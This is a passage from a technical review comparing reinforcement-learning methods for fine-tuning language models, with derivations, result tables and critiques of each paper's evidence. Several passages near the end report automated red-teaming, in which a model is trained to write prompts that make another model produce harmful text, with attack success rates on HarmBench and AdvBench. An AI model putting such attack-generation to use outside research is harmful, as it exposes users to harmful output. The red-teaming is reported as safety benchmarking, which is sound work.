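The main experiments trained Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 MATH problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. MATH500 is a set of 500 test problems, and AMC 2023 is a competition with 40 questions. The times in the table include the sampling that A*-PO does before training.

| Method | Hours | Peak memory use | KL from reference | MATH500 | AMC 2023 |
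|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | – | 62.8% | 39.6% |
| PPO | 20.5 | 93% | 0.133 | 74.4% | 55.5% |
| GRPO | 20.2 | 78% | 0.172 | 73.2% | 55.9% |
| REBEL | 14.7 | 99% | 0.124 | 74.6% | 56.9% |
| A*-PO | 11.0 | 77% | 0.078 | 76.2% | 56.3% |

A*-PO was clearly faster than the other methods, but its accuracy was about the same. On the smaller models, GRPO or REBEL scored slightly higher on MATH500. A*-PO is faster partly because it generates less text. Over 25 passes through the data, it draws 33 responses per problem, including the eight drawn in advance, while GRPO and REBEL draw 50. GRPO also computed its baseline from only two responses per prompt, which makes that baseline noisy.

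A second experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and allowed responses of up to 16,384 tokens. Training took 49 hours with A*-PO, 88 with PPO and 90 with GRPO. Average accuracy on four competition sets was 21.6% for A*-PO, 21.5% for PPO and 21.0% for GRPO. Given 32 attempts at each problem, the model trained with PPO solved 55.0% of the problems at least once, compared with 50.8% for A*-PO.

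The samples drawn in advance also show which prompts to drop. A prompt on which all eight responses fail will probably teach the model little, and dropping these prompts cut the training time of the 3-billion-parameter model by 28% without lowering its accuracy.

### OAPL: training on stale responses

Large training systems usually generate text with one piece of software and compute gradients with another. The two can assign different probabilities to the same text even with the same weights, and the copy of the model that generates text often has older weights. Either difference makes the responses off-policy, so an error in the baseline no longer cancels.

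Ritter and colleagues accept this mismatch instead of correcting it with importance weights. Their method, OAPL, uses the generating copy as the reference policy. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses from this copy, computes $\hat V(x)$ from their rewards, and trains on the same responses by minimizing the squared residual. After a fixed number of updates, it loads the new weights into the generating copy and discards the old responses.

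With a single temperature, the group estimate has a convenient property. If every residual is zero, the probabilities of the responses in a group change by factors that average exactly one, because

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{(r_i-\hat V)/\tau}=1.$$

When one of four cover letters gets a thumbs-up, that letter becomes 2.85 times as likely and each of the others 0.38 times as likely, so an estimate that is too low doesn't pull the policy toward the group as a whole. However, if no letter gets a thumbs-up, $\hat V$ is 0 and matches every reward, so the group gives no signal. With the true baseline of 0.41, all four letters would become less likely.

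Ritter and colleagues also use separate temperatures for the estimate and the loss, so the optimal policy at the loss's temperature no longer minimises the loss exactly. The reference also changes each time the generator receives new weights. Matrenok and colleagues show that $K$ rounds at temperature $\tau$, each starting from the previous optimum, lead to the same policy as one round at $\tau/K$. OAPL can therefore end up far from the original model even if each round stays close to its own reference.

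The math experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model and updated the generator every 50 steps. OAPL outperformed GRPO with importance weights on three sets of competition problems, although GRPO trained on responses that were at most one step old. OAPL also kept the model's responses more varied. Training remained stable when the generator lagged by up to 100 steps.

For programming, Ritter and colleagues tried to match DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with a modified form of GRPO. They started from the same base model, drew eight responses per problem and dropped the problems with no correct response. They then trained for about 400 updates before generating new data for a second round. On 279 LiveCodeBench programming problems, their model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, using about 200,000 generated responses compared with DeepCoder's 650,000.

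Some of DeepCoder's responses had a shorter length limit. Counting each of those as half a response reduces its total to 580,000, still almost three times OAPL's. But the reported OAPL model was chosen from four checkpoints by its score on the test itself, and DeepCoder scored lower in this comparison than its developers had reported. The results are therefore stronger evidence that OAPL needs less data than that it is more accurate. Unlike A*-PO's results, they also show that a sampled baseline can work on stale data, provided that a program can score the responses.

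### Changing the reward so that $Z$ is fixed

Sampling works reasonably well for ratings of 0 and 1 because $e^{r/\tau}$ takes only two values. Many reward models give scores on a continuous scale, where rare high scores can dominate $Z(x)$. Matrenok and colleagues analyse normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1. At $\tau=0.1$, a reasonably precise estimate of $Z(x)$ would take about $e^{100}$ samples per prompt, or more than $10^{43}$ (they round this to $10^{40}$). $V^*$ then lies $1/(2\tau)=5$ standard deviations above the mean. A sampled estimate of $V^*$ can't exceed the best score in the sample, which with ten responses averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

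Their method, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), replaces each reward with the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher:

$$r_q(x,y)=\Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[r(x,y')\le r(x,y)\right].$$

A response that beats 90% of the reference policy's responses gets 0.9. If scores are continuous, a fraction $u$ of the reference responses have a quantile of at most $u$, for every $u$ between 0 and 1. Quantiles are therefore uniformly distributed on every prompt, and the partition function becomes an integral with a simple answer:

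$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{u/\tau}\,du=\tau\left(e^{1/\tau}-1\right).$$

With this reward, the baseline $\tau\log Z$ is the same for all prompts, so KTO's assumption of a single baseline would be correct. The baseline is close to $1+\tau\log\tau$ when $\tau$ is small. At $\tau=0.1$ it is 0.77, so only responses in the top 23% for their prompt should become more likely. It rises to 0.95 at $\tau=0.01$ and 0.99 at $\tau=0.001$.

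The normalizer is now exact, but QRPO must still estimate the quantiles. Before training, it generates $n$ reference responses per prompt and scores them with the same reward model. It estimates the training response's quantile as the share of reference responses that score no higher. The training response may come from any source. For a true quantile $q$, the estimate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, which is at most 0.16 with ten reference responses. The estimate is unbiased because QRPO doesn't take the logarithm of the average.

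### What the quantile leaves out

The quantile keeps the order of the responses to a prompt but discards the distances between their scores. The quantiles of the top two answers don't depend on how much better the best one is. The quantile also discards the general level of the scores for a prompt, so the best of many bad answers gets almost 1 and the worst of many excellent answers gets almost 0.

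As a result, the optimal policy moves equally far from the reference on every prompt, whether or not there is much to gain. Matrenok and colleagues show that for small $\tau$ this policy resembles picking the best of $1/\tau+1$ reference responses, or the best of 11 at $\tau=0.1$. They can also transform the quantile $u$ with a function $f$, which makes $Z$ the integral of $e^{f(u)/\tau}$ from 0 to 1. This can give the rewards a chosen distribution, such as a bell curve, but it can't restore the differences between prompts. Quantiles also become less informative once the policy is much better than the reference, because most good responses then score close to 1.

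The uniform formula does not hold for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because many responses tie. If the reference policy succeeds with probability $p$, every success has a quantile of 1 and every failure has a quantile of $1-p$. For the cover letter, the quantiles are 1 and 0.8. Both exceed the baseline of 0.58 that the uniform formula gives at $\tau=0.5$, so even the letters that users dislike would become more likely.

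Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate formula for rewards with only a few values, which requires counting how often the reference policy earns each one. With 0/1 ratings it becomes

$$Z(x)=(1-p)\,e^{(1-p)/\tau}+p\,e^{1/\tau},$$

so the normalizer again depends on the prompt's unknown success rate. The quantile reward also changes which ratings matter, because the gap between a success and a failure is now only $p$. On a prompt with a 5% success rate, a thumbs-up makes a response just 1.10 times as likely, compared with 5.60 times under the original reward. For the cover letter, the optimal policy's success rate falls from 65% to 27%. QRPO is therefore a poor match for a log of thumbs, unless someone first trains a reward model that gives finer scores.

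### How QRPO compared

The chat experiments used two datasets and two starting models, Llama 8B and Mistral 7B. Matrenok and colleagues compared their method with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, a relative of DPO that adjusts for response length. They trained 225 models with each method and chose the best settings on separate validation data. All four methods used scores from the same reward model, but DPO and SimPO used the scores only to determine which response was preferred.

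The first four rows below give win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test with an adjustment for response length. The last row gives the average percentage of tests that the generated programs passed on LeetCode problems.

| Model and data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
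| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama, LeetCode | 30.2 | 22.3 | 26.1 | 32.7 |

QRPO was first or tied for first in every row, though some margins were small. Its consistent lead over REBEL is the most informative result, because REBEL uses the same numerical scores but needs two responses to cancel the normalizer. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computing the normalizer exactly, because QRPO also replaces the scores with quantiles.

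The low temperature used for the best chat results is another reason for caution. At $\tau=0.0003$, the baseline is about 0.998. Matrenok and colleagues used one reference response per prompt on Magpie-Air, so the estimated quantile there is either 0 or 1. A response that loses to the reference response therefore starts with a residual of −0.998, and one that wins or ties starts with 0.002. Training then consists almost entirely of lowering the probability of responses, and depends on the model generalising toward better ones. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge this. They saw rapid improvement followed by sharp deterioration at small temperatures, and advise against such settings for models that must handle many kinds of task.

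At $\tau=0.1$, training behaved more as the theory predicts. In the preference pairs, the preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45, on either side of the 0.77 baseline. Training made the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. More reference responses also helped at this temperature when the training data came from the reference model. With data from a stronger model, one to three were enough.

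### Adding up the logged responses

Reward Partition Optimization (RPO), the method of Faye and colleagues, generates no new responses. It collects the logged responses $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to a prompt and computes

$$\hat Z(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y_j)/\tau},\qquad \hat V(x)=\tau\log\hat Z(x).$$

The policy then trains on the squared residual with this baseline. Faye and colleagues describe the formula as an empirical estimate of $Z(x)$, though it isn't a sample mean. The true $Z(x)$ sums the same kind of term over every possible response. If the logged responses are all different, $\hat Z(x)$ includes only a few of those terms, so it must be smaller than $Z(x)$.

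For text, it is smaller by many orders of magnitude. If each token in a 100-token response has probability one half, the whole response has probability of about $10^{-30}$. With four such responses, $\tau=1$ and rewards near zero, $\hat V$ is about −68, but the true $V^*$ can't be lower than the reference policy's mean reward.

A low baseline raises the total probability of the logged responses, and RPO's formula takes this to the limit. Setting every residual to zero gives

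$$\pi(y_i\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)\,e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x)\,e^{r_j/\tau}},$$

and these probabilities already add up to one over the logged responses alone. In the earlier example where the logged cover letters hold 1% of the reference policy's probability, the formula gives a baseline of about −1.89. The liked letters become 324 times as likely and the disliked ones 44 times as likely, which leaves no probability for any other letter. The ratings still affect the balance between logged letters, but most of the training signal is imitation.

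Replacing the sum with a sample mean wouldn't solve the problem for UltraFeedback, the training data in these experiments. Its responses come from other models, so the mean of $e^{r/\tau}$ estimates the average over those models' responses instead of the reference policy's.

### RPO against DRO

Faye and colleagues compared RPO with DRO, KTO and supervised fine-tuning on three T5 models and three decoder-only models (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B), the design that most current chatbots use. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged pairs of responses. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred RPO to DRO on held-out UltraFeedback prompts and on two outside tests. The paper labels the outside results inconsistently, so the table follows the paper's statement that scores above 50 favour RPO.

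| Model | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-XL (3B) | 85.1% | 56.1% | 51.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 88.9% | 57.4% | 52.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 89.5% | 58.1% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.8% | 58.7% | 52.6% |

RPO's large lead on UltraFeedback mostly disappears on the outside tests, perhaps because RPO mainly learned to imitate the responses in UltraFeedback. On the held-out prompts, RPO also beat supervised fine-tuning, KTO and DRO by nearly the same margin, between 89% and 90% for LLaMA, so that test barely distinguished the three baselines.

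On FlanT5-XL, all methods stayed fairly close to the reference policy. On the decoder-only models, DRO's KL divergence kept growing, most strongly for LLaMA and Qwen, while RPO's stayed limited. DRO's responses still overlapped more with the best UltraFeedback answers than responses from KTO or supervised fine-tuning did.

Such growth could come from errors in the value network, but the paper doesn't report the network's predictions. Another possible cause is the learning rate of 0.0001, which was used for all methods. That rate had worked for DRO on T5, but Brantley and colleagues used one 100 times smaller for full training of models with up to 7 billion parameters. Faye and colleagues also fixed $\tau$ at 1 for every method. The results show that DRO can drift on decoder-only models, but they don't show that a well-tuned version would drift.

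RPO's low divergence is hard to reconcile with its printed formula, whose target puts all the probability on a few logged texts. The code may use a different estimate, or training may have stopped far from the target.

### Fewer responses per prompt

Faye and colleagues also tested RPO after removing some of UltraFeedback's four responses per prompt. The table gives the results for LLaMA-3-8B. ROUGE-L measures overlap with the best UltraFeedback answer, and the last column gives GPT-4o's preference for RPO over supervised fine-tuning.

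| Responses per prompt | ROUGE-L | Win rate against supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.344 | 89.1% |
| 3 | 0.341 | 89.5% |
| 2 | 0.333 | 87.4% |
| 1 | 0.322 | 85.4% |
| 4, without $\hat V$ | 0.312 | 87.0% |

Quality fell as responses were scarcer, although the win rate was slightly higher with three responses than with four on all six models. The row with one response matters most for a log of user ratings. There, the printed formula gives $\hat V=r+\tau\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and the residual divided by $\tau$ becomes

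$$\frac{r-\hat V}{\tau}-\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=-\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

Because the reward cancels, training imitates disliked responses as strongly as liked ones. If the code used a sample mean instead, the baseline would equal the reward and the policy would stay at the reference. The ratings would have no effect in either case, so the 85.4% win rate must have another source, possibly a weak opponent. In the QRPO experiments, supervised fine-tuning on preferred UltraFeedback responses lowered Llama's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 18.1% to 9.8%, which suggests that even the starting model, without further training, could beat an opponent fine-tuned this way.

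## Learned partition networks in reasoning training, 2025 to 2026

Researchers working on generative flow networks, a method for designing molecules and other structured objects, independently derived DRO's loss and called it trajectory balance. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used it in *FlowRL* to train reasoning models, with a small network that predicts $\log Z(x)$ from the prompt. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced that network with an average over a group of responses, arguing that the network added noise and instability without helping. Their evidence comes from training on fresh groups of responses, where a poor baseline does little harm, so it applies much less to logged data with one rating per prompt.

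### Trajectory balance

A generative flow network builds an object step by step, for example by adding fragments to a molecule. Each finished object $y$ has a positive score $R(y)$, and the network learns to produce $y$ with probability $R(y)/Z$, where $Z$ is the unknown sum of all the scores. A chemist can then sample many different promising molecules instead of repeatedly getting the top-scoring one.

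Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, learn $Z$ together with the policy. For a sequence of states $s_0,\dots,s_n$ that ends in $y$, their loss is

$$\left(\log\frac{Z_\phi\prod_t P_F(s_t\mid s_{t-1})}{R(y)\prod_t P_B(s_{t-1}\mid s_t)}\right)^2.$$

The forward policy $P_F$ chooses the next step. The backward policy $P_B$ gives the probability of each possible previous state, which matters because different orders of assembly can produce the same molecule. Text written from left to right has only one order, so $P_B$ is always 1, and the product of the forward probabilities is $\pi(y\mid x)$.

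For alignment, let $Z_\phi$ depend on the prompt and set the score to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. With $V(x)=\tau\log Z_\phi(x)$, the loss becomes

$$\left(\log Z_\phi(x)+\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\tau}\right)^2=\frac{1}{\tau^2}\left(r(x,y)-V(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2.$$

This is DRO's squared residual divided by $\tau^2$, without the factor of one half in DRO's loss. In the cover letter example, where $V^*\approx0.41$ and $\tau=0.5$, a partition network should output about 0.82.

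Trajectory balance for text is a special case of path consistency learning, which gives the same squared residual when the whole response counts as one action. More generally, *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) proves that the quantities a flow network learns are exponentiated soft values. It also shows that trajectory balance on the policy's own samples has the same average gradient as a policy gradient with $\log Z$ as its baseline. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) also treats flow networks as a form of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

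Dividing by $\tau$ also removes the imbalance between policy and baseline that DRO-V corrects in its policy gradient. Whitammer and colleagues still found that giving $Z$ a higher learning rate than the policy helped. $Z$ was a single number in their problems, whereas alignment requires a separate value for every prompt.

### A group average in place of the network

Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, had already dropped the learned $Z$ six months before FlowRL. In their system, TBA, some GPUs generate responses continuously and add them to a shared buffer, while another GPU trains on responses from the buffer. For each prompt it takes $K=20$ responses and computes

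$$\hat V(x)=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(r_j-\tau\ell_j\right),$$

where $\ell_j$ is the log-ratio of response $j$. With this baseline the loss becomes a variance, as in DRO-P, but among the responses to one prompt instead of across prompts. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) describes an earlier use of this variance loss in work on flow networks.

Like the best-fitting value in path consistency learning, the group average matches $V^*(x)$ only once the policy is optimal. But if the responses are independent samples from one model, using their own average multiplies the expected loss by $(K-1)/K$ without moving its minimum. A small group therefore makes training noisier but does not bias it. The formula also contains no exponential of the reward, so it avoids the fluctuations of a sampled log-partition, which also cause problems in mirror descent.

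TBA's main gain was speed. On GSM8K, it raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 40.3% to 54.6% in 82 minutes on four GPUs. That was about 50 times as fast as VinePPO, a PPO variant that reached similar accuracy, and 1.5 times as fast as asynchronous DPO, which was slightly less accurate. On summarising Reddit posts, TBA was about five times as fast as asynchronous DPO, and a 410-million-parameter model trained with it reached the same 86% win rate as one trained with PPO.

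The third task was automated red-teaming, in which a model learns to write prompts that make another model produce harmful text. TBA finished 6.6 times as fast as ordinary trajectory balance on Llama models but used eight GPUs instead of one, so its total GPU time was slightly higher.

Old responses still reduce performance, although the loss allows them in theory. On the summaries, the win rate was 67% when 40% of the prompts used responses from the latest batch, and 82% when half did. On GSM8K, Bartoldson and colleagues set this share to 95%. They didn't compare the group average with a learned $Z$, so their results show that the average works, but not that it works better than a learned $Z$.

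### FlowRL

Zhu and colleagues went back to a learned normalizer. Their partition network has three layers, each as wide as the language model's hidden states, and starts from random weights. It takes the average of the model's final-layer hidden states over the prompt's tokens and outputs $\log Z_\phi(x)$. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, whose hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, the network has about 26 million weights. DRO's separate value network was far larger relative to its policy.

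The full loss is

$$w\left(\log Z_\phi(x)+\frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\tau}\right)^2,\qquad w=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\right).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the slightly older copy of the policy that generated it. No gradient flows through the importance weight $w$. The reward $\hat r$ is the original reward after subtracting the mean reward of its group of eight responses and then dividing by the group's standard deviation. The best setting was $\tau=1/15$.

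Zhu and colleagues divide the log-ratio by length because responses could run to 8,192 tokens, and the gradients of such long sums exploded. The division also changes the target. Setting the residual to zero gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=|y|\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\tau}-\log Z_\phi(x)\right),$$

so a 1,000-token response behaves as if the temperature were 1/15,000. When lengths differ, $\log Z_\phi(x)$ also no longer adds the same constant to every response's log-probability. FlowRL's network therefore doesn't learn the $V^*(x)$ of the original objective.

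Normalising the rewards within each group leaves the network with even less to learn, because subtracting the group average already does most of what the baseline would do. A group's rewards then average zero whether the problem is easy or hard. On fresh responses, the best-fitting $\log Z_\phi(x)$ is therefore minus the average log-ratio per token, which starts at zero and stays small unless the policy moves very far. By comparison, if half the answers in a group are correct, the reward term $\hat r/\tau$ is 15 for the correct ones and −15 for the others.

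Before the length division, FlowRL's target is the optimal policy of the usual KL-penalised objective. Zhu and colleagues present the method as matching a distribution of rewards instead of maximising reward, but this contrast applies to reward maximisation with little or no KL penalty, which can concentrate on a few kinds of solution.

The experiments covered six math benchmarks, including AIME competition problems and MATH-500, and three programming benchmarks (LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and Codeforces). Codeforces results are competitive-programming ratings, and all other scores are average accuracies over 16 attempts.

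| Model and test | Before training | PPO | GRPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, math average | 23.0 | 32.0 | 32.5 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, math average | 22.7 | 43.3 | 38.3 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, LiveCodeBench | 30.7 | 35.1 | 32.8 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, HumanEval+ | 80.9 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Codeforces | 887 | 1403 | 1314 | 1549 |

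FlowRL had the best average score at both model sizes but did not lead on every test. On the AMC 2023 competition, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.5% with FlowRL and 64.5% with GRPO. GPT-4o-mini rated how varied each method's solutions to AIME problems were, and FlowRL's score was nearly twice PPO's.

Without the importance weights, the 7-billion-parameter model's average math score fell from 35.6% to 26.7%. Zhu and colleagues also varied the temperature, but they never removed the partition network or replaced it with something simpler, so their results don't show whether the network helped.

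### The evidence against the partition network

Liu and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran that test in 2026. They expect the partition network's output to be close to noise for much of the run, because the network starts from random weights and has only a few hundred updates to learn its task. The language model gets the same number of updates but is already well trained and needs only modest changes.

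To check this, they replaced $\log Z_\phi(x)$ at every step with a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, chosen to match the network's usual outputs. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 36.2% on math with random numbers and 35.6% with the network. In a small synthetic problem with three separate peaks, the two versions also behaved almost identically after 500 steps, and neither found the peaks.

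At 32 billion parameters, however, the network scored 48.4% and the random numbers 44.7%, so the claim that the network contributes almost nothing rests mainly on the smaller model. The test also makes it easy for random numbers to match the network, because they are small next to reward terms of around 15, the network has little to predict, and a baseline that ignores the response hardly changes the average update when responses are nearly fresh.

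Their second piece of evidence is the size of the gradients over 421 training steps.

| Method | Median gradient norm | Mean | Steps above one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0 |
| FlowRL | 1,140 | $3.2\times10^{14}$ | 55 |
| GFlowRL | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0 |

FlowRL was clearly unstable, but the table doesn't show why. If the network's outputs usually stay within a few units of 0.5, they could cause such spikes only by sometimes going far outside that range. The FlowRL figures come from a public log of Zhu and colleagues' training, not from a matched run. A direct test would compare these figures with the random-number version's gradients, which the paper doesn't report.

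The third complaint is the engineering burden of a second network, which needs its own optimiser state and has to stay synchronised across many machines. Liu and colleagues report no measurements of this burden. The second network adds 26 million weights to the language model's 7 billion, so the extra memory is small and the inconvenience probably lies in the added code and coordination.

A version with a constant $\log Z$ reached only 25.3% on the 7-billion-parameter model. This is hard to reconcile with the 36.2% reached with random numbers, which amount to a constant plus noise, so the two versions must have differed in some other way.

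### GFlowRL's average and its clipping

GFlowRL estimates the normalizer from the group of responses that GRPO-style training already generates:

$$\log\hat Z(x)=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(\frac{r_i}{\tau}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}\right).$$

This is TBA's average divided by $\tau$, with probabilities from the copy of the model that generated the responses. As printed, the estimate uses the full log-ratio but the loss divides that ratio by length, so an implementation should use the same scaling in both.

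Liu and colleagues then limit the influence of outliers. They compute a gap for each response when it is sampled,

$$g_i=\log\hat Z(x)+\frac{1}{|y_i|}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}-\frac{r_i}{\tau},$$

clip it to the range from $-\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ to $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$, and minimise

$$w_i\left(\mathrm{clip}(g_i)+\frac{1}{|y_i|}\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^2.$$

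A response with a high reward has a negative gap, so the loss raises its probability. Liu and colleagues make $\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ the smaller bound so that upward pushes can be stronger than downward ones. With the signs as printed, however, $\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ limits the upward pushes, so making it smaller has the opposite effect.

The clipping may do much more than guard against outliers. The training settings list 0.2 and 0.28 under the same two symbols as the clipping bounds, with 16 responses per prompt and a default temperature of $\tau=1/8$. Suppose one of the 16 answers is correct, with rewards of 0 and 1. Before the policy has moved, $\log\hat Z$ is 0.5, so the wrong answers have a gap of 0.5 and the correct one has a gap of −7.5. If the listed numbers are the clipping bounds, all 16 gaps fall outside them, and the same happens in every group with both correct and wrong answers.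 Each correct answer then gets a fixed push up and each wrong answer a fixed push down, regardless of the exact value of $\log\hat Z$.

The temperature results fit this reading. Average math accuracy stayed between 36.4% and 38.2% as $1/\tau$ rose from 1 to 15. FlowRL's network would also give nearly every response the right sign, because its outputs are small compared with the reward terms. Clipping alone might therefore have stabilised FlowRL, but Liu and colleagues didn't try that combination.

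Without clipping, GFlowRL's math average fell from 40.9% to 37.0%, only 1.4 points above FlowRL. Part of the drop may come from shorter training. The paper gives 100 steps for its ablations, including the temperature experiment, in which the full method scored 38.2%.

### Where GFlowRL does better, and where FlowRL keeps up

The table compares the methods on the same kinds of tests as before. The last two rows are for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks.

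| Model and test | GRPO | FlowRL | FlowRL with random numbers | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, math average | 32.5 | 35.6 | 36.2 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, math average | 38.3 | 48.4 | 44.7 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, LiveCodeBench | 32.8 | 37.4 | – | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, HumanEval+ | 80.1 | 83.3 | – | 84.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Codeforces | 1314 | 1549 | – | 1646 |
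| Qwen3-30B-A3B, math average | 75.8 | failed | – | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, math average | 82.4 | failed | – | 83.4 |

On the ordinary models, GFlowRL's lead over FlowRL is small except on 7-billion-parameter math. FlowRL scored higher on AIME 2025 at both sizes, with 10.8% against 9.8% and 21.9% against 18.8%. The comparison also isn't closely matched. The GRPO and FlowRL scores for these models were probably copied from Zhu and colleagues' paper, since they match apart from rounding. Zhu and colleagues trained with eight responses per prompt, compared with 16 for GFlowRL, and the two papers list different sampling settings for evaluation.

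FlowRL's failure to converge on either mixture-of-experts model is stronger evidence that it has a problem. In these models, the software that generates text and the software that trains on it can route the same token to different experts, which makes the data somewhat off-policy. GFlowRL trained stably on both models. On the larger one, it raised the average score from 81.3% to 83.4% in 30 steps, while GRPO took 100 steps to reach 82.4%.

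FlowRL also failed in a red-teaming experiment, where the reward is noisier than in math. GFlowRL's attacks succeeded 79.5% of the time on the HarmBench test set, compared with 75.0% for SEMA, the best earlier method. On AdvBench the success rates were 82.5% and 80.1%, but the training prompts also came from AdvBench, so HarmBench is the fairer test.

Liu and colleagues blame the partition network for these failures. But GFlowRL changes both the normalizer and the clipping, and they didn't test either change on its own in the settings where FlowRL failed. The results are a good reason to prefer GFlowRL's recipe for large-scale training on fresh responses, but they don't establish that a learned normalizer has to fail there.

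### Ratings from a log

GFlowRL's estimate can't replace a value network when each prompt has one logged response. With $G=1$ and the same length scaling throughout, the gap is zero whatever the rating, as with any baseline fitted to a single response. FlowRL's reward normalisation also fails, because a single rating has a standard deviation of zero.

The success of random numbers in FlowRL doesn't carry over to single ratings either. Fresh noise at every step averages out to a constant, so the random version of FlowRL effectively uses one shared baseline. At $\tau=0.5$, a mean of 0.5 for $\log Z$ corresponds to $V=0.25$ for every prompt. That happens to be right for the software bug with a 10% success rate, but far too low for the synonym request, where $V^*$ is 0.95. In FlowRL, group normalisation had removed such differences in difficulty, and training on nearly fresh responses made the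 remaining errors mostly harmless, but neither safeguard is available with a log of single ratings.

The argument about training time does apply to logs, but it is easier to address there. Training on a log requires no text generation, so each update takes less compute, and the DRO experiments ran for 20,000 to 40,000 steps instead of a few hundred. One could also train the value network on the logged ratings before updating the policy, so that its predictions aren't random when policy training begins, but none of these papers includes this step.

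Clipping the residual does not require a group of responses, so it is the part of GFlowRL that could most easily be used in training on single ratings. The bounds would have to be wider, because users disagree. Liu and colleagues point out that clipping has no effect at the exact solution, where every residual is zero, but that assumes each response has one definite reward. When users rate the same response differently, individual residuals stay large even at the best fit. Tight bounds would then make the updates from all ratings nearly equal in size, and the policy would follow the majority opinion, as it does with KTO.

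## The mean reward as a stand-in for the log-partition, 2025 to 2026

The simplest baseline for a group of responses is their mean reward. In 2025, Moonshot AI used it in place of $V^*(x)$ to train its reasoning model Kimi k1.5. The mean is too low whenever rewards differ, and a 2026 analysis showed that this error acts as an extra penalty on large changes to the policy. The penalty helps when correct answers are rare and groups are small. A log with one rating per prompt has no group of responses to average, but a network can learn to predict a prompt's typical rating. KL-Regularized Policy Optimization (KLPO), a method from 2026, includes ways to turn such predictions into baselines.

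### What the mean leaves out

The optimal policy satisfies $r-V^*=\tau\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for every response. Averaging both sides over the reference policy's responses gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)]-V^*(x)=-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

and therefore

$$V^*(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)]+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

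In the cover letter example, the mean reward is 0.20 and $\tau=0.5$. The optimal policy makes good letters 3.24 times as likely and bad ones 0.44 times as likely, so the divergence from the reference to the optimal policy is $-(0.2\log3.24+0.8\log0.44)\approx0.42$. Multiplying this by $\tau$ gives 0.21, and adding the mean reward gives 0.41, the value found before. The training penalty uses the divergence in the opposite direction, which came to 0.47.

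Using the mean reward drops the KL term. The table shows how much that matters when ratings are either 0 or 1, in which case the mean reward equals the success rate.

| Mean reward | $V^*$ at $\tau=5$ | $V^*$ at $\tau=0.5$ | $V^*$ at $\tau=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
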